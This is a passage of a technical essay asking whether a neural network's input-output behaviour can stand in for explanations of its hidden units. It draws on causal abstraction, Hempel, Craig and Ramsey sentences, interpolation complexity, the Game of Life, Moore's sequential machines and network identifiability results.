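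Both descriptions pass the swap test. According to the first, copying g1 from (9, 3) into (2, 5) should give 2·6 − (2 − 5) = 15, and the network does output 12 − 2 + 5 = 15. According to the second, copying the higher reading should give 9 − 2 = 7. We make this swap by raising g1 + g3 from 5 to 9 without changing g2 − g1, for example by setting g3 to 9, and the network outputs 0 − 2 + 9 = 7. Only the second description includes a step that works out which reading is higher, but the experiments support both, so they don't settle whether Network 2 performs that step.

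Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem systematically. They trained very small networks on simple true-or-false functions so they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found different circuits within one network that each reproduced its behaviour, and different interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. A larger network has more parts to choose from, so size alone seems unlikely to remove the problem.

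Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The rule that g1 + g3 is the higher reading is one such map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Under assumptions that Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if all maps are allowed.

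This happens because a complicated map can do the computing itself. Suppose a hidden layer only copies the two readings. A map could take the copies, work out which is higher, and label the result "the higher reading", although the layer never compared them. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". These models can't do the task, but with a flexible enough map they scored 100% on the swap test for an algorithm that can.

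### How mechanists can reply

One reply is to restrict the maps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already hold that interpreting a network requires some theory of how networks store information. For example, researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into simpler features, assume that features combine linearly and that few are active at once. A restriction like this blocks the trick with random weights, but the explanation is then only as reliable as the theory behind the restriction. The restriction can also leave more than one explanation, since both descriptions of Network 2 use linear maps.

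Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend science, which is that physics predicts new observations so well that it would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted a network's activations at every layer, and the results of interventions on them, but was far from the network's real mechanism. They conclude that each network has a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. The argument is reasonable when someone states a hypothesis first and tests it afterwards, but much weaker when the match came from searching a vast number of maps, because a match is then unsurprising. Even a good match supports only the claim that an explanation is roughly right, and both descriptions of Network 2 can be roughly right.

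Méloux and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. The two descriptions of Network 2 meet this standard equally well, because they rearrange the same equation and so give the same result for every possible change to the hidden units. The diamond's owner needs more. If one good description of the camera model includes a step that registers the theft and another doesn't, the owner still won't know whether to call the police.

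Mechanists can also point out that behaviour leaves even more possibilities open. Swapping activations ruled out "find the higher reading and subtract the lower" for Network 1, which no test of its outputs could have done. This is a good reason to look inside a model, but it does not show that every explanation must name a mechanism.

Proof doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* proposed in 2026 using a solver to prove that a circuit matches a short program, but a different program that made the same decisions would also pass. To choose between the programs, researchers would still have to compare each one's intermediate steps with the circuit's, which requires deciding which maps between the two sets of steps to allow.

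There might also be a unique mechanism that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that a model relies on but no human could grasp. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good enough explanations. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weaker version is true, and they leave it to others to prove or refute it.

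## What is lost when internal terms are removed

The law that the alarm sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 1 predicts every alarm without mentioning hidden units. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science argued about whether all of science could work this way. Physicists explain observations in terms of electrons and fields, which nobody can see, and the philosophers asked whether physics could make the same predictions without those terms.

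Philosophers call words like "blue" and "hard" *observational terms*, and words like "electron" and "gene" *theoretical terms*, but they have never found a sharp line between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the objection that if observing something means perceiving it without instruments, then people who wear glasses don't observe what they see through them. Rudolf Carnap, who relied on the distinction, accepted that it was a matter of degree. In a neural network the line is sharp, because every number is an input, an output or something in between, but someone who has the weights can observe the numbers in between too.

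### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) starts with a crude law, "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it." But some kinds of wood sink, and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. If we count "specific gravity" as a theoretical term, we can still replace it with its definition wherever it occurs, and every prediction stays the same. Hidden units can be removed in the same way, because each has an equation that defines it.

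Some psychologists wanted to remove inner states from their theories too. B. F. Skinner described a chain of three links: an observable event that affects an animal, the resulting change in its inner state, and the behaviour this state produces. If each link determines the next, then the first determines the third, and a psychologist can study that connection directly. Clark Hull similarly asked why anyone should "use several equations where one would do".

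Hempel turned these arguments into a dilemma. The purpose of theoretical terms is to connect observations with one another. If they don't do this, science doesn't need them. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, so science still doesn't need them.

### Craig's replacement theorem

Most theoretical terms have no definition as simple as that of specific gravity, so we can't remove them just by substituting their definitions. William Craig showed in 1953 that a theory can do without them anyway, and he explained the result to philosophers in 1956. If a computer can check whether any given statement is an axiom of the theory, then there is a second theory with exactly the same observational consequences, whose axioms use only observational terms and can also be checked by a computer.

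One way to build the new theory is to make every observational consequence of the old one an axiom. A computer can list these consequences by working through all possible proofs and keeping each conclusion that contains no theoretical terms. To check whether a statement is an axiom, the computer can search the list. It will eventually find the statement if it is there, but if it isn't, the search will never end, because the list is infinite.

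Craig's solution was to write the first consequence once, the second twice, and the nth n times, joined by "and". If the third consequence is "Ice floats on water", the third axiom is "Ice floats on water and ice floats on water and ice floats on water." The repetition adds nothing to the meaning, but it shows where on the list to look. To check a statement, the computer counts the copies, produces that many consequences, and compares the last one with the statement. This always comes to an end. (If a statement divides into copies in more than one way, the computer tries each way.)

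Some premises, like the earlier one about things being above one another, have no strongest consequence in the smaller vocabulary. For these, Craig's theorem provides an endless list of consequences instead. Theoretical terms are therefore dispensable in principle, but the replacement is a poor explanation. It has infinitely many axioms, in whatever order the computer proved them, and the computer can't produce them without the original theory.

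### Hempel's answer

Hempel answered the dilemma by arguing that theoretical terms do more than let us deduce some observations from others. They also make a theory simpler and support inductive reasoning, in which evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

Hempel's example is a theory in which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin, and catches fire in air warmer than 30°C. A chemist who finds something with the first three properties may infer that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it cool. But if we count "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term, the theory has no observational consequences except logical truths. It doesn't imply that everything with the first three properties is white phosphorus, and if no white phosphorus existed, the theory would be true however things smelled or burned. Craig's replacement for the theory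 would therefore contain only logical truths and give the chemist no reason to expect a fire.

(Hempel later changed his mind about the general picture of theories he had used in this paper. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him calling it misleading.)

Inductive support matters less to someone who knows all of a network's weights, because the equations then fix the output for every input. For that person, economy is the more important of Hempel's two reasons. Inductive support matters more to someone who has seen only a sample of the outputs, since a guess about hidden units might help them predict the rest, much as the chemist's guess helped predict the fire.

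### Ramsey's alternative

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested another way to remove theoretical terms in a paper he wrote in 1929. We replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there is" in front. The *Ramsey sentence* for Network 1 is:

There are two quantities such that the first is always ReLU(x1 − x2), the second is always ReLU(x2 − x1), and y is always their sum.

A Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory, and it is a single sentence of about the same length. The one above doesn't specify that the two quantities are hidden units, or that any network computes them. It is therefore also true of Network 2, whose output is the sum of the same two quantities. This makes it an input-output explanation, although it still has the form of Network 1's equations.

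Reasoning with a Ramsey sentence is awkward because its parts don't make sense separately. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time". A later sentence about "the girl" is neither true nor false outside the story. Suppose we know only that y is the sum of two quantities, one for each direction of the gap, but not which comes first. The Ramsey sentence stays true if we add "and at (2, 5) the first quantity is 3", and also if we instead add "and at (2, 5) the first quantity is not 3", because we can take the quantities in either order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes it hard to explain how scientists reason deductively with theoretical terms, since in classical logic a statement and its negation can't both be true.

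Another objection is that a Ramsey sentence can be too weak. The one for white phosphorus is that there is some property such that everything with it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, and so on. This is true in any world, because a property that nothing has satisfies it. The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Demopoulos and Friedman applied it to Ramsey sentences in 1985. As *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* summarises it, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true, roughly, whenever the theory fits the observations and the world contains a suitable number of things. People who want to know a network's mechanism can make the same objection, because h1 and h2 exist as functions of the readings whether or not a network computes them.

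In unusual cases, a Ramsey sentence is stronger than all the theory's observational consequences together. Van Benthem gives the example of a theory that contains every first-order truth about the order of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus the claim that a certain collection of numbers has members but no smallest one. The numbers satisfy every consequence that is only about their order, but they don't satisfy the Ramsey sentence, because every collection of them with any members has a smallest one. This can't happen with a network, because its hidden units have values for every input.

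### Measuring economy

Logicians can measure how economical a formula is by counting its parts. Koopmann and colleagues describe two ways to count. One counts each distinct part once, however often it occurs, as if the writer could name a part and reuse the name. The other counts every occurrence. If each of ten steps uses the previous result twice, a description with names has ten lines, but the original input occurs 2^10 = 1,024 times when every part is written out in full.

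That doesn't prove the long version is necessary, because a different formula might do the same job in less space. Researchers conjecture, but nobody has proved, that some formulas become much longer without reuse, however anyone rewrites them. Here "much longer" means that the length grows faster than any fixed power of the original length, such as its square or cube.

Koopmann and colleagues show that if, as conjectured, some formulas that reuse their parts have no short equivalent without reuse, then some interpolants must be much longer than the statements they connect, at least when every part must be written out in full. We can name each part of such a formula and write one short definition for each name. Together, these definitions determine the formula's value from its original atoms. If interpolants without reuse were always reasonably short, we could use one to get a short explicit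 definition of that value in terms of the atoms alone. That definition would be a short equivalent of the original formula without reuse, which contradicts the conjecture.

This result fits deterministic networks well, because a network's equations are a list of definitions of this kind. ReLU units can also compute "and" and "not". If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − a is "not a". A network can therefore carry out any such list of definitions. If the conjecture is true, some networks have a short description that names their hidden units, but any description that uses only inputs, "and", "or" and "not" is very long.

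The formula can easily be kept short by keeping the definitions as abbreviations. An input-output explanation can include the definition "Let d be the larger of zero and x2 − x1" and then use d repeatedly, because d is defined from the readings. It omits only the claim that the network computes d. So the length of a fully written-out formula is not a good argument for internal explanations, unless abbreviations are forbidden. Finding out which abbreviations are useful may still require looking inside the network.

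### When nothing defines the missing terms

Two other results concern a harder problem, in which the premise limits the terms we want to remove but doesn't define them. Koopmann and colleagues allow reuse for these results.

Suppose a premise describes which exams have students in common and states that a certain timetable with ten time slots avoids every clash. If we remove all the terms that describe the timetable, the strongest remaining consequence is that *some* ten-slot timetable avoids every clash. But propositional logic cannot express "there is some timetable", so the uniform interpolant has to be a test that we can apply directly to the list of shared students.

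*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check a finished timetable, even though finding one can be very hard. *P/poly* is, roughly, the class of problems that have, for each size of input, a formula that gives the right answer every time and whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

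Koopmann and colleagues prove that propositional logic has reasonably short uniform interpolants if and only if P/poly contains all of NP. This means we can always remove terms and keep the result reasonably short only if every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a compact direct test. Most researchers think it very unlikely that such tests always exist, but nobody has ruled it out. Disproving it would also settle the famous open question of whether P equals NP.

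The mathematician Daniele Mundici proved a similar result for ordinary interpolants. *coNP* is the class of problems for which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Some problems are in both NP and coNP, such as whether a number N has a factor greater than 1 and less than K. The factor itself proves a "yes", and a complete list of N's prime factors, none below K, proves a "no".

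We can turn this into a premise and a conclusion:

- **Premise:** F is a factor of N, and it is between 1 and K.
- **Conclusion:** L is not a complete list of N's prime factors in which every number is at least K.

The premise entails the conclusion, and they share only N and K. An interpolant must be true exactly when N has such a factor, so it has to decide this without being given F or L. Mundici proved that if propositional logic always has reasonably short interpolants, then P/poly contains every problem that is in both NP and coNP, including this one. That would threaten encryption that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Akbar Tabatabai (2025), in *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation*, describes how logicians use assumptions from cryptography to construct implications whose interpolants should be hard to compute. In some proof systems, an interpolant can always be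 computed easily from a short proof, so such implications can have only long proofs there.

Both theorems are conditional, and neither suggests that removing hidden units makes an explanation much longer when reuse is allowed. The network's equations already provide a compact test, since we can use them to calculate the output from the inputs. But the theorem about uniform interpolants becomes relevant if an explanation also leaves out some of the *inputs*. Suppose a bank wants a rule, using only half of an applicant's features, for when approval is guaranteed whatever the other half are. The features in the rule don't determine the missing ones, so the rule may have to be very long even if the network is small.

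*The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (ten Cate, Kuijer and Wolter, 2026) proves without any such assumption that, in many logics of necessity and possibility, the size of the smallest interpolant can grow exponentially with the size of the implication. The same has been proved for propositional logic when both the statements and the interpolant may use "and" and "or" but not "not".

### Twenty bits

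Some behaviours also provably require a long explanation if it must be a list of cases. An example is computing the *parity* of 20 bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

When each reading is 0 or 1, the alarm network computes the parity of the two bits, because the gap between them is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To find the parity of 20 bits, we give the first two to a copy of this network, give its output and the third bit to another copy, and continue until we have used all the bits. This takes 19 steps, so a description that names each result has 19 short lines.

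Now suppose we have to list conditions on the bits, where each condition guarantees an odd number of ones. Every condition must specify all 20 bits, because changing a bit it left out would change the answer. Each condition therefore covers only one input. Half of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, so the list needs 524,288 conditions.

It would be wrong to blame all of this on the missing names. Here are several ways to write the same function.

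| Description | Length |
|---|---|
| Named steps | 19 steps |
| List of cases | 524,288 cases, each mentioning 20 bits |
| Named steps, with each name replaced by its definition | 1,572,862 mentions of a bit |
| A formula that repeatedly divides the bits in half | 448 mentions of a bit |
| "The number of ones is odd" | one line |

The third and fourth descriptions use only "and", "or" and "not". In both, "exactly one of A and B is true" becomes "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which mentions A and B twice each. The third substitutes the 19 steps in order, so the early bits go through nearly every doubling. The fourth splits the bits into two halves and requires exactly one of them to have an odd number of ones, then splits each half in the same way, so each bit goes through only four or five doublings. Like the third, it has no names for intermediate results, but it is thousands of times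 shorter.

Other simple rules besides parity also become unmanageable when written as a list of cases. Suppose a visa application has 20 requirements, and an applicant can meet each one with either of two documents. The rule fits on one page, but a list of sufficient document combinations needs at least 2^20 cases. This follows from an example by Koopmann and colleagues.

### Ten tent maps

A second example uses continuous inputs. The *tent map* takes a number x between 0 and 1, and its graph is shaped like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and then falling back to 0. Two ReLU units can compute it:

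T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

If x is at most 1/2, the second unit is zero and the result is 2x. If x is above 1/2, the result is 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x.

We can apply the same map ten times, putting each result back in. A network with 20 ReLU units can do this, using two for each step. Starting from x = 0.3, the results are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8.

After one step, the graph has two straight pieces, each covering the full range of outputs from 0 to 1. The next step folds each piece in the middle, which makes four. After ten steps there are 2^10 = 1,024 pieces. A description in terms of x alone might list 1,024 rules, such as "If x is between 307/1024 and 308/1024, the output is 308 − 1024x." For x = 0.3, this rule gives the correct output, 308 − 307.2 = 0.8.

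But the whole list is equivalent to one line:

The output is the distance from 1024x to the nearest even integer.

For x = 0.3, 1024x is 307.2, which is 0.8 away from the nearest even integer, 308. This works in general because the tent map turns any number d between 0 and 1 into the distance from 2d to the nearest even integer. If the result d after some number of steps is the distance from a number z to the nearest even integer, then 2z is 2d away from twice that integer, which is also even. So 2z and 2d are equally far from their nearest even integers, and that distance is the next result. We start with z = x, and doubling it ten times gives 1024x.

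The one-line description is short because it uses "nearest even integer", a mathematical term that many readers already know, just as "odd" shortened the description of parity. It doesn't mention hidden units or intermediate steps. A better vocabulary for inputs and outputs can therefore replace internal terms that seemed necessary. But these two functions were chosen because they have neat descriptions, and a network trained to assess loans or write text may not have one.

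### When the internal explanation is longer

Internal explanations can also be long. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, found an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together at each step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, called a *glider*, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

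In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano (2022) imagines scientists who can't see the Game of Life grid and don't know its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. The scientists see this happen 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. They train a model to predict the sensor readings, and it does so by filling a grid with random cells and running the Game of Life on it.

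"B often fires 100 steps after A" is a short and accurate description of the model's output. To explain why this happens, we have to describe the grid inside the model. The random cells sometimes contain a glider, and if nothing gets in its way, it crosses A and reaches B 100 steps later. A rough calculation based on this explanation gives a rate of 0.004% for the pattern, which is less than half the true rate but far closer to it than the estimate we get by assuming that A and B fire independently.

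A glider in the Game of Life has only five cells, but other regularities could depend on much larger patterns. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the game's rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but the only explanation for a correlation might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Describing an arbitrary pattern of that size takes 250 bits, one for each cell. There is no limit to the size of such patterns, so an explanation can be far longer than a complete statement of the rules.

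This matters for ARC's plan to use explanations to tell real diamonds from fake ones. People don't need to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can find and apply it. The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than the model it explains, so ARC can't simply assume that it can find the explanation while training the model.

ARC replies that a long explanation may still be easy to find. Gliders affect the sensors only because they often appear by chance when the model runs, so a computer that searches random grids for about as long as the model spends simulating them should find gliders too. ARC conjectures that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. It had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

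## How far behaviour fixes internal structure

The scientists had to describe a grid inside their model to explain why sensor B fires after sensor A. Someone with only the model's outputs would first have to infer that the grid was there. Mathematicians have studied how much can be inferred in the best case, where someone knows the output for every input. An internal property is *identifiable* if the input-output function determines it, usually up to harmless changes such as renumbering the hidden units.

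### Agreement on some inputs and on all inputs

The two alarm networks agree for all readings from 0 to 10. If a faulty sensor sends a negative reading, they disagree unless the two readings are equal, because Network 2's copies of the readings can't go below zero. At (−3, 0), for example, Network 1 outputs 3 and Network 2 outputs 0.

A tester who can try negative readings will soon find this difference. But an engineer could repair Network 2 by adding two hidden units for the negative readings:

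g4 = ReLU(−x1)
g5 = ReLU(−x2)
y = 2·g1 − g2 + g3 + g4 − g5

This repaired version, Network 3, outputs |x1 − x2| for all readings. At (−3, 0), for example, g4 is 3 and the other units are at zero, so the output is 3. Network 3 has five hidden units and Network 1 has two, but they give the same output for every input. A tester would need other information, such as the number of hidden units, to tell them apart.

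### Moore's sequential machines

Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A *sequential machine* is in one of a finite number of states. Each state has an output, and each input moves the machine to a state that depends only on the current state and the input. The tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but cannot see the states.

Suppose the machine is a lamp with one button. The lamp is off at first, and three presses turn it on, off and on again. A lamp with two states that the button switches between would do this, but so would a lamp with four states that then stays on for ever. Even after a million presses, the lamp might have a million and one states and be about to do something new. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently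 later.

A limit on the number of states removes this difficulty. Suppose the tester knows that the lamp has at most three states, and call the first one A. The first press turns the lamp on and puts it in state B. The second press turns it off, so it is now either back in A or in a third state, C. If it is in C, the third press, which turns the lamp on, must return it to B, because B is the only state in which the lamp is on. In either case the lamp will alternate for ever, so three presses are enough to predict the result of every later one.

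The lamp's outputs don't reveal whether it has two states or three. In the three-state version, states A and C are *equivalent*: any series of presses gives the same outputs from A as from C. The most we can identify from behaviour is the smallest machine that produces it, which we get by merging equivalent states and dropping any that the machine never reaches.

The same reasoning works for larger machines. If two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, some series of at most 2n − 2 inputs will show it. We can prove this by sorting the states of both machines into groups by their outputs, then splitting the groups by what happens after one input, after two, and so on. Once an extra input splits no group, further inputs won't split one either. The number of groups starts at two or more and ends at 2n or fewer, so there are at most 2n − 2 rounds of splitting. A tester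 who can restart the machine can therefore identify its behaviour with a finite number of tests, although a machine with two buttons and ten states might need 2^18 = 262,144 of them.

Moore also proved that a tester can know a machine's full structure and still be unable to find out which state it started in. A lamp with a red button and a blue button can be such a machine.

| State | Lamp | Next state after red | Next state after blue |
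|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

No two of these states are equivalent, but a tester with only one copy of the lamp cannot confirm that it started in state 1. Pressing red first moves the lamp to state 4 from either state 1 or state 3, so later presses cannot distinguish those two starting states. Pressing blue first moves it to state 3 from either state 1 or state 2, so later presses cannot distinguish those two. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A tester with two copies of the lamp in the same state could confirm that they started in state 1 by pressing red on one and blue on the other. Developers can copy and restart software, so this result is less of an obstacle for AI models than for physical machines.

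### Recovering a tanh network

A neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so nobody can identify the network by checking a finite list of candidates. But its hidden units leave traces in the output. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) uses these traces to prove a strong result about networks whose units apply tanh instead of ReLU. The graph of tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

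There is a theorem that if two tanh networks meet certain conditions and give the same output on every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights and biases, up to the order of units within a layer and certain changes of sign. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it does not change the output.

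*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, a summary by Fefferman and Markel, sets out the conditions for recovering a network this way. No weight or bias is zero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratio of any two weights leaving the same unit is not a simple fraction. Weights drawn at random almost certainly meet these conditions. Some such conditions are necessary because two units in a layer with the same bias and incoming weights always have the same activation, so outgoing weights of 1 and 3 have the same effect as 2 and 2.

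The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Tanh is finite for every ordinary number but becomes infinite at a series of evenly spaced complex numbers. In a network with one input, each first-layer unit has its own series of these points, and their spacing and position reveal its weight and bias, apart from the sign. A second-layer unit becomes infinite at points that crowd around those of the first layer, and a third-layer unit at points that crowd around those of the second. Counting the levels of crowding gives the number of layers.

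Another difference from ReLU networks is that if two tanh networks agree exactly over any range of inputs, however small, they agree everywhere. So two alarms built from tanh units could not match exactly for all readings from 0 to 10 and then differ at (−3, 0). But two networks that match only to ten decimal places over a range could still differ widely outside it.

### Creases in a ReLU network

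The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. A crease appears where a hidden unit's output switches between zero and positive. Network 1's graph has one crease, along the line where x1 equals x2.

Suppose we know the alarm's output for all readings, positive and negative, and also know that the network has a single layer of two hidden units. One unit can't produce this output alone, because it is zero on one side of its crease, while the alarm's output rises on both sides. A unit with its crease anywhere else would show up in the graph. There must therefore be two units with creases along x1 = x2, one active on each side. These are h1 and h2, up to their order and scale. (We can multiply h1 by 10 if we divide its outgoing weight by 10.)

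But if we know the output only for readings from 0 to 10, another network with two hidden units also fits:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1 + 10) − 10

At (5, 2), this gives 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, as it should. The second unit is never below its switching point in this range, so its crease doesn't show.

In networks with more layers, the creases also reveal the order of the layers. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that a first-layer unit has a straight crease, while a later unit's crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. The amount of bending depends on the weight between the two units. They showed that one can recover the number of layers and units and all the hidden layers' weights and biases from the full set of creases, up to the order and scaling of the units. They assume that the creases of any two connected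 units cross and that each combination of active and inactive units produces its own flat piece, and they exclude a set of networks that has probability zero.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures with one output and at least two units in every hidden layer, where no layer is wider than the one before. They proved that each such architecture has at least one network whose outputs on a limited region of inputs distinguish it from almost every other network of the same shape, except those that differ only in the order of their units or the scaling of their weights. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular trained network can be identified this way. For example, if the creases in a network's output, where its slope changes abruptly, rarely cross, it may be impossible to tell which layer a crease comes from.

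In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* extended this result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) had required every layer to be at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar compare each network with all others of the same architecture. They also show that any small enough change to the weights of the identifiable networks they construct gives another identifiable network. These results assume that the output is known for all inputs.

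By the same theorem, the number of independent quantities we can learn from the outputs is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit's scale is arbitrary. A network shaped like Network 1 has six weights, three biases (including the output's) and two hidden units, so we can learn seven quantities.

### Where recovery fails

Some networks give the same output for every input and have no spare units, but still differ by more than the order and scale of their hidden units. Suppose an alarm has three sensors, and its output is the highest reading minus the lowest. Two different networks can each compute this by adding up three hidden units.

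| Hidden units | Activations at (1, 4, 6) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3), ReLU(x3 − x1) | 0, 0, 5 | 5 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x2), ReLU(x1 − x3) | 3, 2, 0 | 5 |

Both networks have the same three creases, but each unit is active on opposite sides of its crease in the two networks. Grillo and Montúfar trace ambiguities of this kind to a cancellation. Here, the differences x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x3 − x1 always add to zero. A small change to the weights would usually break the cancellation.

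Other failures persist when the weights change slightly. In the simplest case, a hidden unit is never above zero, so its weights can vary without affecting any output. Deleting the unit solves that problem, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that deletion doesn't always work by constructing networks in which no unit is redundant, yet the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing any output. A small change to the weights of such a network gives another network with the same problem. One architecture can therefore include both networks that can be identified from their outputs and networks that can't. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) had already found that the number of independent quantities that can be determined from the outputs varies from one setting of the weights to another.

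If a network is identifiable, its behaviour and architecture together imply every fact about its hidden units, up to the symmetries. This gives limited support to the view that inputs and outputs are enough, because the theorems establish only that the weights can be recovered, and the same weights can fit two descriptions of the mechanism, as in Network 2. The theorems also cover only fairly simple networks. For transformers, Grillo and Montúfar cite work from 2025 that has only begun to classify the symmetries.

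### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small transformers can learn different ways to do the same arithmetic. They trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12 instead of 59, so 8 + 6 = 2.

Both main algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, for example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees.

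- **Clock:** Add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees.
- **Pizza:** Find the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 2, this point lies on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the halfway points between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. The trained networks work with 59 numbers, and because 59 is odd, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums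 right, and with three it got 91.4%.

No new input can separate a clock network from a pizza network by its answers. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and both kinds of network get them all right. But before it answers, a network gives a score to each of the 59 possible answers, and these scores do reveal the difference. For a single circle, the scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
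pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. For the right answer, the clock score doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are, but the pizza score falls towards zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on the difference between the two numbers. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The two networks are functionally equivalent if the output is the answer, but not if it is the list of scores.

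The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes easy. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers.

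Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both work like an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from several of its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks all compute the same geometric map but divide it into different intermediate steps.

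These papers describe the networks at a more abstract level, where the two algorithms match, but the difference in scores remains. Similarly, Networks 1 and 3 both "find the difference and ignore its sign", although their hidden units differ. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on how detailed a description of the mechanism must be.

Further training would probably separate the pizza and clock networks, though Zhong and colleagues compared finished networks and didn't test this. Training follows gradients, and they found that in the pizza network, small changes to its representation of either number have almost the same effect on the right answer's score, while in the clock network the effects differ.

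### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) studies networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image that shows its whole behaviour. The activations of each hidden unit also form an image, so its internal activations are as easy to see as its behaviour.

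Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Hidden units in the Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognisable features of the picture, while those in the trained copies tend to be disorganised patchworks, which Kumar and colleagues call *fractured entangled representations*. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes one copy's activation patterns for a picture of a butterfly as asymmetric, although the image it draws is nearly identical to the original. The reconstruction theorems don't cover this case, because they apply only to networks whose outputs match exactly.

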